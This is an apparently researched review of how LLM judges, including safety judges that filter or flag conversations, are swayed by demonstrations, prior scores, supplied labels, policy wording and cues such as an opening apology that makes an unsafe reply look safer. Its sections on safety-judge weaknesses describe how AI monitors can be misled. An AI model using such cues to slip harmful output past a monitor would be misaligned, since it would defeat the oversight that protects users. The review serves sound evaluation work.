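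The safest conclusion is that a small judge can become much too lenient when most of its examples are acceptances. Whether it can become too strict when most are rejections remains open, because the researchers tried only one such set, with three rejections out of four. They also tested only one judge, which had 8 billion parameters and chose between two verdicts. The examples contained no justifications, so the experiment can't show whether judges copy reasons.

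### How much depends on which demonstrations are drawn?

Results from single-demonstration prompts can also depend heavily on which demonstration happens to be used. Ahmad and colleagues tried five demonstrations, and the pipeline's score ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% on NExT-QA and varied by 14 points on MSVD-QA. These scores are the rates at which the judge accepted answers, and the demonstration could affect both the answers and the judge's verdicts.

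Without demonstrations, the NExT-QA score was 55.1%. A researcher who happened to use only the best of the five draws of demonstrations would have reported an improvement of 16.1 points. With only five draws, the average improvement of 5.9 points is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.126).

Scores varied much less among prompts with four demonstrations, apart from the acceptance-heavy set. The other four sets, including one that the label-balance comparison excluded, scored within 4.2 points of each other on NExT-QA and 2.1 on MSVD-QA. This makes it unlikely that the acceptance-heavy set did poorly by chance. It also suggests that a few more demonstrations can make a judge more consistent if their verdicts are not lopsided.

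But being steady didn't make the judge accurate. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It never exceeded 0.36 between the judge and the human assessment, compared with about 0.69 between the two people. Balanced demonstrations, one of the remedies the researchers recommend, kept the average close to the human figure, but many individual verdicts were still wrong.

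### Scores left over from earlier rounds

A judge can see past verdicts even when its prompt contains no demonstrations. Some systems send a text back for revision until a judge accepts it, and the prompt for the new round may still contain the previous score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether this score affects the next one. In psychology, anchoring is people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen.

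The researchers used 20 texts of moderate quality, including summaries, code reviews, stories and factual answers. Eight judges scored each text from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring criteria. In another, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers chose that score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it carried no information about the text.

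| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share accepted (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when the prompt contained the extra information, although two of the reductions were tiny. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose small score changes could be due to chance. The same model became very lenient in the video pipeline, so a judge that withstands one kind of influence may still be vulnerable to another.

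The judges did not simply copy the prior score. For one story, Kapetanovic and colleagues recorded the probability of each digit at the start of GPT-4.1's score. Without a prior score, the probability of "5" was 93%. With one, "4" became almost certain, whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. GPT-4.1 behaved differently on a summary, where each additional point in the prior score raised the new score by about 0.27.

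The attempt number and the layout of the added text may also have contributed, because the researchers didn't test the prior score alone. It may have been reasonable for the judges to respond to the score, since nobody told them it was random and a real low score would be some evidence of a weak text. But a developer who runs a second evaluation usually wants an independent opinion, and most of these judges would not provide one.

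#### Earlier labels

A second experiment used 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three categories by whether they complied with the rules. An older classifier had put 222 of them in the wrong category. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when the prompt left out the classifier's label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included it.

GPT-4.1 gave that wrong label in 81.5% of cases when the prompt included it, and in 65.8% of cases when the prompt did not. The two models often made the same mistake independently, so counting every match as a copy would greatly exaggerate the effect.

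For the other 219 messages, which the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers put a wrong label in the prompt. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these messages correctly without any label, and it changed 17 of those 167 (10.2%) to the wrong label it was shown.

The examples still affected GPT-4.1's decisions when it was asked to reason through the criteria first. In a test on one summary, the drop in score grew from 0.43 to 0.63. On the messages, 20 of 149 correct classifications (13.4%) changed to the wrong label, although the sample is too small to show that reasoning made things worse. With an instruction to ignore earlier scores and labels, the wrong labels no longer reduced overall accuracy on the messages, but the drop in the summary's score was about the same as without it.

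### Do the stated reasons reveal the influence?

Kapetanovic and colleagues required a written rationale with each score but analysed only the scores. *The Silent Judge* (2025) also examined the rationales, in an experiment that attached invented dates and sources to the responses being compared. Judges preferred responses dated 2025 to those dated 1950, and responses attributed to an expert or another person to those attributed to a language model. On one of the two datasets, swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16%. Yet the rationales never mentioned the dates or sources.

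A developer reading the justifications would therefore have found no sign of this bias. Turpin and colleagues found a similar omission when the correct option in every demonstration was (A). Justifications would probably not mention the effect of label balance either, since a judge would rarely write that it accepted an answer because most of the demonstrations were acceptances. But the judge in the video pipeline gave no reasons, so this remains an inference.

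#### When the verdict stays and the reason changes

A judge's reasons may shift even when its verdict does not. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, looked for such shifts by changing labels attached to unchanged texts. They call a judge cue-invariant if an irrelevant cue C affects neither its ranking r nor its explanation e. With the texts X held fixed, this means

Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X) and E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X],

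where φ is some measurable property of the explanation, such as its similarity to a description of the label.

Five LLM judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries. In most experiments, the same language model had written both summaries, but the labels attributed one to a language model and the other to an older extractive method. Other conditions had no labels, reversed labels, or "placebo" labels that sounded credible but conveyed no information. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one judged 94 to be ties and the other 92.

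With an ordinary prompt and no labels, each judge chose the first summary in 460 to 550 of 1,000 pairs. When the labels attributed that summary to a language model, each judge chose it in 750 to 1,000. In most cases, the judges chose it as often, or nearly as often, after the labels were reversed. A preference for summaries attributed to a language model should have reversed too. Tapwal and colleagues describe the results for reversed labels as negligible anchoring in one place and strong anchoring in another.

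In another test, the two summaries were identical and only their labels differed. The judges called at least 97.6% of these pairs ties, so the labels alone had almost no effect when the texts were the same.

The measurements of the explanations are also hard to use. Tapwal and colleagues define the change in an explanation as

δ = (1 − cos) / 2,

where the cosine compares the explanation's embedding with that of the explanation given without labels. They report values of about 0.75 to 0.81 for cases where the verdict stayed the same. That would require cosines between about −0.5 and −0.6, which would mean that two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries had embeddings pointing in largely opposite directions. This is implausible. The figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which the researchers also define.

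Another measure is the share of explanations that are closer in meaning to the label favoured by the cue than to the other label. This share was below half for every model, and the highest was about 0.43, for Mistral 7B. Without the same measure for unlabelled summaries, we can't tell whether the label affected the explanations at all.

#### A structured prompt without reasoning first

Tapwal and colleagues also tested a "structured chain of thought" prompt, which they say requires notes and scores on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before the verdict. The prompt they print names these four criteria, but it has the judge give its verdict first and then explain it in two to four sentences, as the ordinary prompt does. If the judges received the printed prompt, they wrote no reasoning before giving their verdicts.

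The results therefore can't show that chain of thought makes judges more susceptible to labels, even though the researchers report larger shifts with the structured prompt than with the ordinary one. The two prompts also had different starting points. With the structured prompt and no labels, Gemma 2 9B chose the first summary in only 97 of 1,000 pairs, because it called most of the others ties. Adding labels raised this to 680. With the ordinary prompt, labels raised the number from 540 to 1,000, a smaller increase only because 1,000 was the maximum.

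In a third method, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge writes notes on each criterion with quotations from the texts, assigns scores using only those notes, and then adds up the scores to reach a verdict. Judges using this method called 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs ties, and the labels barely changed this. Ties were usually the right verdict for these pairs, but a judge that calls nearly everything a tie would also appear unaffected by labels. The label experiments don't show whether judges using this method would still pick the better summary when there is one.

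Despite the problems with the figures, the design suggests a useful check on a judge's reasons. A developer can keep the case fixed, change something irrelevant, such as the order of any demonstrations in the prompt, and compare the justifications. If the verdict stays the same but the main reason changes, the verdict probably doesn't depend on either reason alone.

### When demonstrations help

Many developers add demonstrations to make verdicts more consistent, and there is some evidence that this works. In *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to rate solutions to grade-school mathematics problems from 1 to 10. When it rated the same solutions twice without demonstrations, nearly half of the ratings differed. They then added up to 128 demonstrations, each with a rating and a reason that GPT-4o had written earlier. The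 more demonstrations they added, the more often repeated ratings agreed.

Another kind of prompt gave many problems and solutions without evaluations, then four complete demonstrations. The unevaluated examples hardly improved consistency. Song and colleagues conclude that the written reasons matter, but the printed prompt shows that these examples lacked ratings as well as reasons. Complete demonstrations could have improved consistency mainly by showing how GPT-4o had used the scale from 1 to 10. GPT-4o also wrote each new reason after its rating, so only the reasons in the demonstrations could have affected the rating.

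More consistent ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, since a judge that gives every solution an 8 is perfectly consistent even when the solutions differ in quality. To assess quality, Song and colleagues had GPT-4o compare its own evaluations, and it judged those written with many demonstrations to be better. The comparison wasn't independent, because a model may favour evaluations that resemble its own earlier ones. The study is also from 2024 and covers only one type of problem.

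*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared how demonstrations and built-in reasoning affect a judge's accuracy. The study tested three small Qwen3 models, with thinking mode on and off, on pairs of responses from RewardBench. The demonstrations were pairs shown with the correct verdict. Each test pair appeared in both orders, so a judge could not gain by always preferring the first response.

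| Qwen3 4B | Everyday chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations, no thinking | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 1.0× |
| Seven demonstrations, no thinking | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 83.6% | 8.2× |
| Thinking, no demonstrations | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 89.7% | 1.8× |

Seven demonstrations raised the average by 4.5 points and needed about eight times as much computation, while thinking raised it by 10.5 points with less than twice the computation. Thinking's advantage came mainly from difficult conversations and reasoning tasks such as mathematics and code. The demonstrations did better on safety.

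Demonstrations may have helped the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, partly by showing it how to format its verdict. It failed to use the required format in 6.7% of everyday conversations without demonstrations and in none with seven, while its accuracy rose by 4.2 points. The 4-billion-parameter model rarely made such mistakes, so format can't explain much of its improvement.

Thinking also made the 4-billion-parameter judge less sensitive to irrelevant information. When Jayarao and colleagues added a claim that 90% of people preferred one of the responses, its verdicts were 91.8% consistent on average with thinking and 86.6% without. By contrast, asking GPT-4.1 to reason did not reduce its anchoring. Qwen3's thinking mode comes from training, whereas GPT-4.1 was following an added instruction, but the two studies also used different tasks and cues, so it is unclear which difference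 explains the contrast.

The comparison doesn't include a reasoning judge given demonstrations, a combination that Wang and colleagues found could lower accuracy on difficult mathematics. Jayarao and colleagues also scored only the verdicts, so their results give developers a good reason to try a reasoning model as a judge but don't show whether its justifications reflect the case more accurately.

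## What does this mean for judging safety?

Demonstrations helped Jayarao and colleagues' small Qwen3 judge more on safety than its thinking mode did, but it is unclear how they affect the reasons a safety judge gives. No published study appears to compare the justifications that safety judges write under zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts, or to measure how often those justifications repeat the demonstrations. The idea that safety judges copy reasons is therefore an inference from other tasks, mainly from Alazraki and colleagues' measurements on school mathematics and the experiments on copied labels.

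### What a wrong reason costs

Researchers use safety judges to score a model's responses to test requests. Companies can also use them to filter single messages or to pick out conversations for a person to review. In a test score, false alarms and missed harms can cancel out, as the video judge's errors did with balanced examples, but each wrong verdict in a filter still blocks a harmless message or lets a harmful one through. A person reviewing a long queue of flagged conversations may read the judge's one-sentence justification and open the conversation only if that sentence looks doubtful. A well-written reason copied from a prompt example doesn't look doubtful, so the reviewer may miss the mistake.

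These errors are hard to see in overall figures because harm is often rare. Zhuo, Yang and Peng (2025), in *Combating Toxic Language*, cite a study of GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, in which only 6 of 1,000 discussions were toxic. Suppose a judge monitors 10,000 conversations and 60 are harmful, the same rate. If it catches 54 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, about one in ten of its 551 flags is right. If misleading vocabulary raises the false-alarm rate to 6%, reviewers have another 99 harmless conversations to read. If the judge instead misses six more harmful conversations because they resemble none of its examples, its misses double from 6 to 12, but its accuracy falls by only 0.06 percentage points.

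Agreement figures can mislead in the same way. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six LLM judges assess chatbot replies in six languages. The replies answered requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. One judge, Command-A, gave matching safety verdicts across languages 98.7% of the time, but its Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.09. This happens when a judge gives nearly every reply the same verdict, so the high percentage is little evidence of how it would treat replies that deserve a different one.

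### Two errors from one demonstration

The constructed toxic-gas example can produce a false alarm and a missed harm. In the false alarm, the judge repeats the demonstration's reason and calls the harmless bathroom advice unsafe because the advice and the demonstration both mention cleaning products and toxic gas. The short warning not to mix cleaners should have decided the case. A filter that acted on the verdict would block this warning, which protects the user.

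As an example of missed harm, suppose a user with epilepsy asks what to do about tiredness caused by their epilepsy tablets. The reply suggests a sleep diary and a doctor's appointment, but adds that the user can stop taking the tablets tonight. Stopping epilepsy medication suddenly can cause seizures, so the reply is unsafe. But it has almost nothing in common with the demonstration. A judge that treats the demonstration as a definition of harm might return "safe", because the reply "gives no instructions that could produce toxic gas".

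A reviewer could refute the false alarm's reason by comparing it with the bathroom reply. The reason for passing the epilepsy reply is true, and its only flaw is that it ignores the sentence about stopping the tablets. If the system forwards only flagged conversations, no reviewer will see that reason.

A judge could make both mistakes without seeing any demonstrations. Demonstrations are only one possible cause of each, and existing studies of safety judges point to several others.

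### Wording that judges associate with safety

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested whether superficial wording changes safety verdicts. They gave 11 judges pairs of nearly identical responses, with an apology added to the start of one response in each pair. In one example, the response with the apology says it cannot answer a request for tweets claiming that chemtrails are real, then supplies the tweets anyway. The two responses are equally unsafe, so the judge should call a tie.

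Most judges preferred the apologetic version. GPT-4 Turbo's share of pairs in which it called that version safer was 97 percentage points higher than its share for the original. The gap was 83 points for GPT-4o. Command R favoured the original by 49 points, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

Chat models often refuse harmful requests with an apology, so judges could have learned in training that apologies go with safe responses. If so, an apology affects the verdict much as a phrase shared with a demonstration might, even though no demonstration in the prompt contains an apology. The effect was smaller in a more realistic test, where the judges compared responses from two different models. Adding apologies to all of one model's responses changed its win rate by up to 15 points.

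Judges that agreed more with human verdicts were not reliably less sensitive to such wording. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain that if most safe responses in a test set contain an apology, a judge can agree with people by detecting apologies, so a high accuracy score doesn't show what the judge relied on. The judges in the study date from 2024 or earlier, but the test would have the same problem with a newer one.

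A stated reason can also depend on the topic alone. Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked for a one-line explanation of every verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the replies in the advice and decision-making group unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields. Although a company might reasonably adopt that policy, the reason applies equally to careful and reckless advice about the same investment, so it is no evidence that the judge examined the reply.

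### Do demonstrations or written reasoning catch more harm?

*R-Judge* (2024) is a benchmark of records in which AI agents, systems that use a language model to carry out tasks, may have done something unsafe. The researchers asked judges for a chain of thought, first without demonstrations and then with two that included reasoning. The demonstrations did not consistently improve performance. The researchers suggest that two cases cannot cover the range of possible risks and may confuse the judges.

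This explanation fits the epilepsy example, since the benchmark contains ten types of risk and two demonstrations can illustrate only a few of them. But the comparison used performance scores, so it doesn't show whether judges gave reasons from the demonstrations in cases where those reasons didn't apply.

Asking for reasoning can also make a judge miss more harm. *Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025) tested four models on 982 texts that people had labelled toxic or not toxic. In the table, recall is the share of toxic texts that the model found, and precision is the share of its "toxic" verdicts that were correct. Each pair gives the zero-shot result first, then the chain-of-thought result.

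| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% → 71% | 70% → 73% | 0.77 → 0.72 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83% → 67% | 72% → 73% | 0.77 → 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86% → 75% | 71% → 72% | 0.78 → 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% → 84% | 66% → 67% | 0.76 → 0.75 |

With chain of thought, every model missed more toxic texts and gained little precision. Claude missed about 74 more of the 465 toxic texts. The reasoning might have led models to find innocent readings of hostile remarks, but the scores aren't enough to confirm this. The reasoning model o4-mini found 90% of the toxic texts with a precision of 71%, so models trained to reason may not have this problem. But this compares different models, and two Llama models further trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had slightly lower F1 scores than the ordinary versions.

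Atil and colleagues also tested few-shot prompts. They report that smaller models fine-tuned for the task consistently did better than prompted models, whether or not the prompts included examples. Nearly half of their test texts were toxic, which makes every model's precision look higher than it would be in monitoring. If only 6 in 1,000 texts were toxic and GPT-4o kept its zero-shot error rates, more than 98% of its flags would be false alarms.

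### Judges that ignore the stated policy

Judges can also make the opposite mistake to copying too much, giving their usual verdict whatever the prompt contains. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) found this in 13 judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and three models built for safety classification. The judges classified users' requests under a policy that treats neutral information about subjects such as self-harm as safe. The researchers then changed the policy. One version made all self-harm content safe and all sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of a listed subject unsafe, even a request for self-harm support services.

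The new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts on 779 requests in four languages, but the judges changed only about 5% on average. Removing the safety definition left their accuracy almost unchanged. The judges apparently used a standard learned in training that happened to resemble the original policy.

Most of the judges could follow an unfamiliar rule when it didn't conflict with that standard. When the policy declared only ball sports unsafe, they classified texts about sport almost perfectly. But some of them, including the Claude models, failed in 15 to 45% of cases when the same rule required them to call harmful requests safe.

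Renaming the verdicts "1" and "2" and removing all mention of safety more than doubled the rate at which judges changed their verdicts under the new policies. Accuracy usually improved too, but a judge that responds more to its instructions can still apply them badly. When judges assessed replies under the stricter policy in the four-language dataset, accuracy fell from 68.4% with the safety labels to 49.4% with the neutral ones.

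The judges did use some information from the prompt. When requests contained slang or references to events after July 2024, a short explanation of them raised the average F1 score by 0.06. Explanations that belonged to other requests made little difference, which is mildly reassuring about irrelevant demonstrations. But an explanation of a slang term has no verdict or justification to copy, and the judges had instructions not to explain their answers. The experiment therefore can't show whether a judge that ignores a policy would also ignore the wording of a reason given in an example.

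### Does it matter how the policy is worded?

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) compared two kinds of change to a safety policy, using judges that assessed records of AI agents' actions. The first kind kept the policy's meaning and changed only its sentence structure, word choice or placement of exceptions. Three annotators had to agree that the rewritten policies were equivalent. The second kind replaced a strict policy with a lenient one.

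Judges sometimes give a different verdict when they receive exactly the same prompt again. The researchers therefore subtracted this variation:

Δ = P(verdict changes after an equivalent rewrite) − P(verdict changes when the same prompt is repeated).

| Judge | Same prompt repeated | Δ, exceptions moved | Δ, all equivalent rewrites | Strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
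| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Moving the exceptions without changing them altered more than 6% of verdicts beyond the baseline for three of the five judges. The largest judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed its verdicts no more often after a rewrite than after seeing the same prompt again.

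The judges responded to the policy's meaning, and its layout had a smaller but real effect. Weng and colleagues conclude that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength", but their figures don't support this. Claude Haiku changed five times as many verdicts when the policy became lenient as when its exceptions moved, and the ratio was larger for GPT-5.4-mini. Of the 516 verdicts that changed under the lenient policy, 515 went from unsafe to safe, as they should.

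They also report that 31% of GPT-5.6 Sol's changed verdicts were "unreasonable", meaning that the case had a clear answer and the verdict changed after an equivalent rewrite of the policy. Since this judge changed its verdicts just as often when the prompt stayed the same, those reversals may be random variation.

A change in verdict can be an improvement. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent refuses an illegal request, and a judge labels the refusal unsafe until the exceptions are moved to the front of the policy. The researchers count the change to "safe" as a measurement failure, but if the agent was correct to refuse, the new verdict is right.

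These results seem to contradict those of Alloula and colleagues, whose judges hardly reacted to new policies. The choice of cases explains part of the difference. Weng and colleagues filled half of their main sample with ambiguous cases, which human annotators had labelled differently under strict and lenient standards. If the strict-to-lenient test had the same mix, about half of the verdicts should have changed. In that case, Claude Haiku and Gemini changed too few verdicts, while DeepSeek changed too many. A lenient policy also only requires the judge to tolerate more risk, whereas a rule that all self-harm content is safe contradicts what most models learn in training.

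When a developer edits an example in a prompt, the prompt's length and layout change as well as its content. Some verdicts may then change because of the new length or layout, not because of the reason given in the example.

### When would a judge follow its examples?

A simple model can reconcile judges that copy with judges that ignore the prompt. Ahmad and colleagues proposed that demonstrations add a constant to the judge's preference for one verdict. Suppose instead that the amount depends on the case:

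L(x) = L₀(x) + d(x).

Without demonstrations, the judge's log-odds of calling case x unsafe are L₀(x), the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "unsafe" to the probability of "safe". The effect of the demonstrations on this case is d(x), and the judge returns "unsafe" if L(x) is above zero.

Suppose the judge would give the bathroom reply a 30% probability of being unsafe, so L₀ is −0.85. If the toxic-gas demonstration adds 1.5, the probability rises to 66% and the verdict changes. Now suppose a company's policy allows a request about self-harm, but the judge gives it a 98% probability of being unsafe, so L₀ is 3.9. A demonstration that correctly labels a similar request "safe" might subtract the same 1.5, but the probability would fall only to 92% and the verdict would still be "unsafe".

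According to this model, a judge follows its demonstrations too closely when it is unsure about a case that superficially resembles one of them, and ignores them when its training strongly favours one verdict. The evidence fits both parts reasonably well. GPT-J copied labels more when the demonstrations were similar to the test sentence, and Alloula and colleagues found that judges changed their verdicts more often on requests with rare words, which their training presumably covered less well. But the model is a way of organising these results, and nobody has measured L₀ and d for a safety judge's demonstrations.

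An organisation needs examples most when its standard differs from the usual one, but if this account is right, that is also when the judge is most likely to ignore them. The examples would have more influence on unfamiliar cases, where a misleading resemblance between an example and the input can do more damage because the judge has little else to rely on.

The model describes verdicts, but the reasons a judge gives for them may behave differently. Safety training gives a judge firm associations between certain subjects and the word "unsafe", but it may not determine which of many possible explanations the judge gives. A judge could therefore reach its usual, correct verdict regardless of the demonstrations and still copy their wording to justify it.

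### Cases or a long code

Other parts of a prompt besides demonstrations can also draw attention to the wrong words. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* compared a prompt containing a detailed safety code with one containing a short code and illustrative cases. In both setups, the model reasoned before it answered. The table shows the percentage of openly harmful requests that each model complied with.

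| Model | No safety reasoning | Long code | Short code and cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 0.64 | 2.56 | 0.32 |
| LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct | 1.28 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Deepthought-8B | 6.22 | 1.61 | 0.32 |

All three models did best with cases, while LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct did worse with the long code than with no safety reasoning. The researchers suggest that models concentrated on the hazards listed in the code and overlooked others. A model could miss the hazard in the epilepsy reply in the same way if the code didn't mention medication.

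The long code also made all three models less helpful with harmless requests. One request was about how to "eliminate jobs" at a company, and the researchers suspect that words like "eliminate" led to refusals. This false alarm resembles the one in the bathroom example, except that the prompt contained rules instead of a demonstration.

The researchers also fine-tuned two of the models on reasoning that used either a detailed code or a short code with cases. The version with cases again gave better results on both harmful and harmless requests, although the models still became somewhat less helpful than before training.

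The short code could account for some or all of the advantage, because no condition used it without the cases. The differences on harmful requests are also a few percentage points at most, and the models were answering requests, not judging other models' replies. The results support trying a short policy with varied cases for a judge, but they don't show that the judge's reasons would fit new conversations better.

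### What a benchmark with one prompt can reveal

In *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) tested 20 models as judges of 2,123 conversations with Replika, an app whose chatbot acts as a friend or partner. All the models received the same prompt, which defines eight kinds of harm and a "no harm" category and gives an example of each. It also contains one sample output with a label, a category, a score and a reason. The reason given is that the AI "attempts to exert control over the user" by suggesting unethical experiments.

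Testing models with the same prompt is enough to compare them under that prompt. Accuracy ranged from 26% for Llama 3 8B to 86% for GPT-4o. Mistral Medium 3 wrongly flagged 417 of the 465 harmless conversations (90%), while Qwen3-4B in thinking mode flagged only 3% of them. But Qwen's overall accuracy was 53%, which means it put only about 41% of the harmful conversations in the right category. It called the rest harmless or chose the wrong kind of harm.

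Ren and colleagues partly misread their results on harmless conversations. Precision in the "no harm" category, the share of a model's "no harm" verdicts that are correct, was below 80% for 16 of the 20 models. They present this as a sign of too many false alarms, but low precision in this category means that the models labelled harmful conversations as harmless. Mistral Medium 3 had perfect precision because it rarely labelled anything harmless.

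The way the researchers built the dataset also affects the scores. They kept only conversations that at least four of six screening models had called unsafe, then included those six among the 20 models they tested. The harmless conversations should therefore be unusually difficult to classify, and false-alarm rates might be lower in ordinary use. With this screening, the six models' false-alarm rates should add up to at least 4, but the published rates add up to only 2.7, perhaps because the screening and the final scoring used different parts of the models' outputs. The person who labelled the conversations revised the labels after seeing the models' predictions, so accuracy partly measures agreement with the other models.

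The benchmark can't show how the examples affected the verdicts, because no run removed or replaced them. Mistral Medium 3 might flag just as many harmless conversations with no examples in the prompt. The models wrote a reason for every verdict, but the analysis covers only the verdicts.

Those unused reasons could still be evidence of copying if models often wrote that the chatbot "attempts to exert control" in conversations where it doesn't. But the prompt's definition of control uses similar language, and a model might do so even without an example. Telling these explanations apart would require another run on the same conversations with a different sample reason.

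## How should examples for a judge be written, chosen and tested?

Before putting a judge to use, any developer can replace the sample reason in its prompt and rerun the same cases. The developer must first decide whether to use demonstrations, how many to include, which cases they show, and whether they give reasons. Most of the evidence on these decisions concerns accuracy. Leaving justifications out of the demonstrations is the only remedy whose effect on copied justifications researchers have measured.

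### Are demonstrations worth using?

Examples can help one judge and harm another on the same task. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B score school essays from three writing tasks, with four or five criteria for each task. When they added three scored essays and some background to the prompt, GPT-4o's ranking moved significantly closer to the human ranking on all 13 criteria. Llama's moved significantly closer on two criteria and significantly further away on three. Because the researchers added the examples and the background together, we can't separate their effects.

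Results on other tasks are also mixed. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025), five Llama models labelled sentences as arguments for a position, against it or neither, and in most cases three examples did not improve their results. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment*, Fox, Robles and colleagues (2026) asked two AI tools how demanding 12 school mathematics exercises were. With eight labelled examples, one tool went from 7 to 8 correct answers and the other from 6 to 9, but so few exercises cannot establish a benefit.

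It therefore makes sense to start with a prompt that has a written standard and no demonstrations. The developer can then add demonstrations and keep them only if the judge does better on human-labelled cases.

### How many?

Adding more examples to a prompt can make a model perform worse. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) gave seven models up to 160 examples of software requirements. The models had to decide whether a new requirement described a function of the program or a quality such as security. On the larger of two datasets, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B did best with about 5 to 20 examples, and their performance slowly declined after that. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral 7B kept improving, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse from the start.

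The number of examples may not be the only cause of the decline. The researchers chose the examples most similar to each new requirement, so every increase brought in less relevant ones.

The best number of examples also depended on the labels. One dataset followed an old version of an industry standard. When Tang and colleagues relabelled it to match the current version, all seven models reached their best scores with fewer examples. They suggest the new labels were closer to what the models had learned in training. The relabelled dataset also had nine categories instead of twelve, which probably made the task easier. If their explanation is right, a judge may need more examples when an organisation's standard is unusual.

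These models classified short sentences without writing out reasons, so the range of 5 to 20 demonstrations may not apply to a judge. A developer could compare 4, 8 and 16 demonstrations on the same labelled cases.

### Should the demonstrations give reasons?

The case for leaving reasons out rests on the lower similarity and more accurate labels that Alazraki and colleagues found in mathematics.

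Leaving out the verdicts as well is riskier. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a Mistral model did worse at detecting posts that promote illegal goods or services when given 32 unlabelled examples than when given none.

Some evidence also favours explaining the scores given to examples. Huynh and colleagues cut the number of example essays in the scoring guides for three writing tasks from between 10 and 18 to three. GPT-4o's agreement with human scores, measured by Kendall's τ (which compares rankings and has a maximum of 1), fell on the two tasks whose examples explained their scores, from 0.437 to 0.387 and from 0.695 to 0.687. On the third task, whose examples had no explanations, agreement rose from 0.629 to 0.644. The researchers suggest that the explanations may have mattered more than the scores, but the third task also had a different type of scoring guide.

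Reasons are most likely to be worth the risk when the verdicts alone don't reveal the standard. A developer who includes them can make copying easy to spot by making each reason specific to its reply. For example, "Tells the user to combine the two cleaners in a closed bathroom" would be obviously false of most other replies, whereas "Gives instructions that could produce toxic gas" fits many replies well enough that a copy could escape notice. Nobody appears to have tested whether specific reasons also reduce copying, and the judge might copy the details too.

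### Which verdicts should they show?

A prompt whose examples were mostly acceptances made one judge far too lenient. Ahmad and colleagues point out that developers can easily write such a prompt by accident, because people tend to illustrate a task with good answers, most of which are acceptances. They recommend using equal numbers of examples for each verdict. They also suggest correcting the judge's verdict probabilities directly, but they did not test this.

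Equal numbers of safe and unsafe demonstrations may not be enough if a demonstration's subject predicts its verdict. If a prompt has two unsafe replies about chemicals and two safe replies about medicine, a judge could learn that chemicals are unsafe and medicine is safe. Each subject should therefore appear with both verdicts. This is a reasonable precaution, but it has not been tested.

### Should the system retrieve similar cases?

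Some systems search a store of past decisions and put the cases most like the new one into the prompt. Similar cases are most likely to fall under the same rule, so the judge can learn a lot from them about how to apply it. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026), prompts with retrieved examples did better than prompts with written category definitions in 11 of 12 comparisons.

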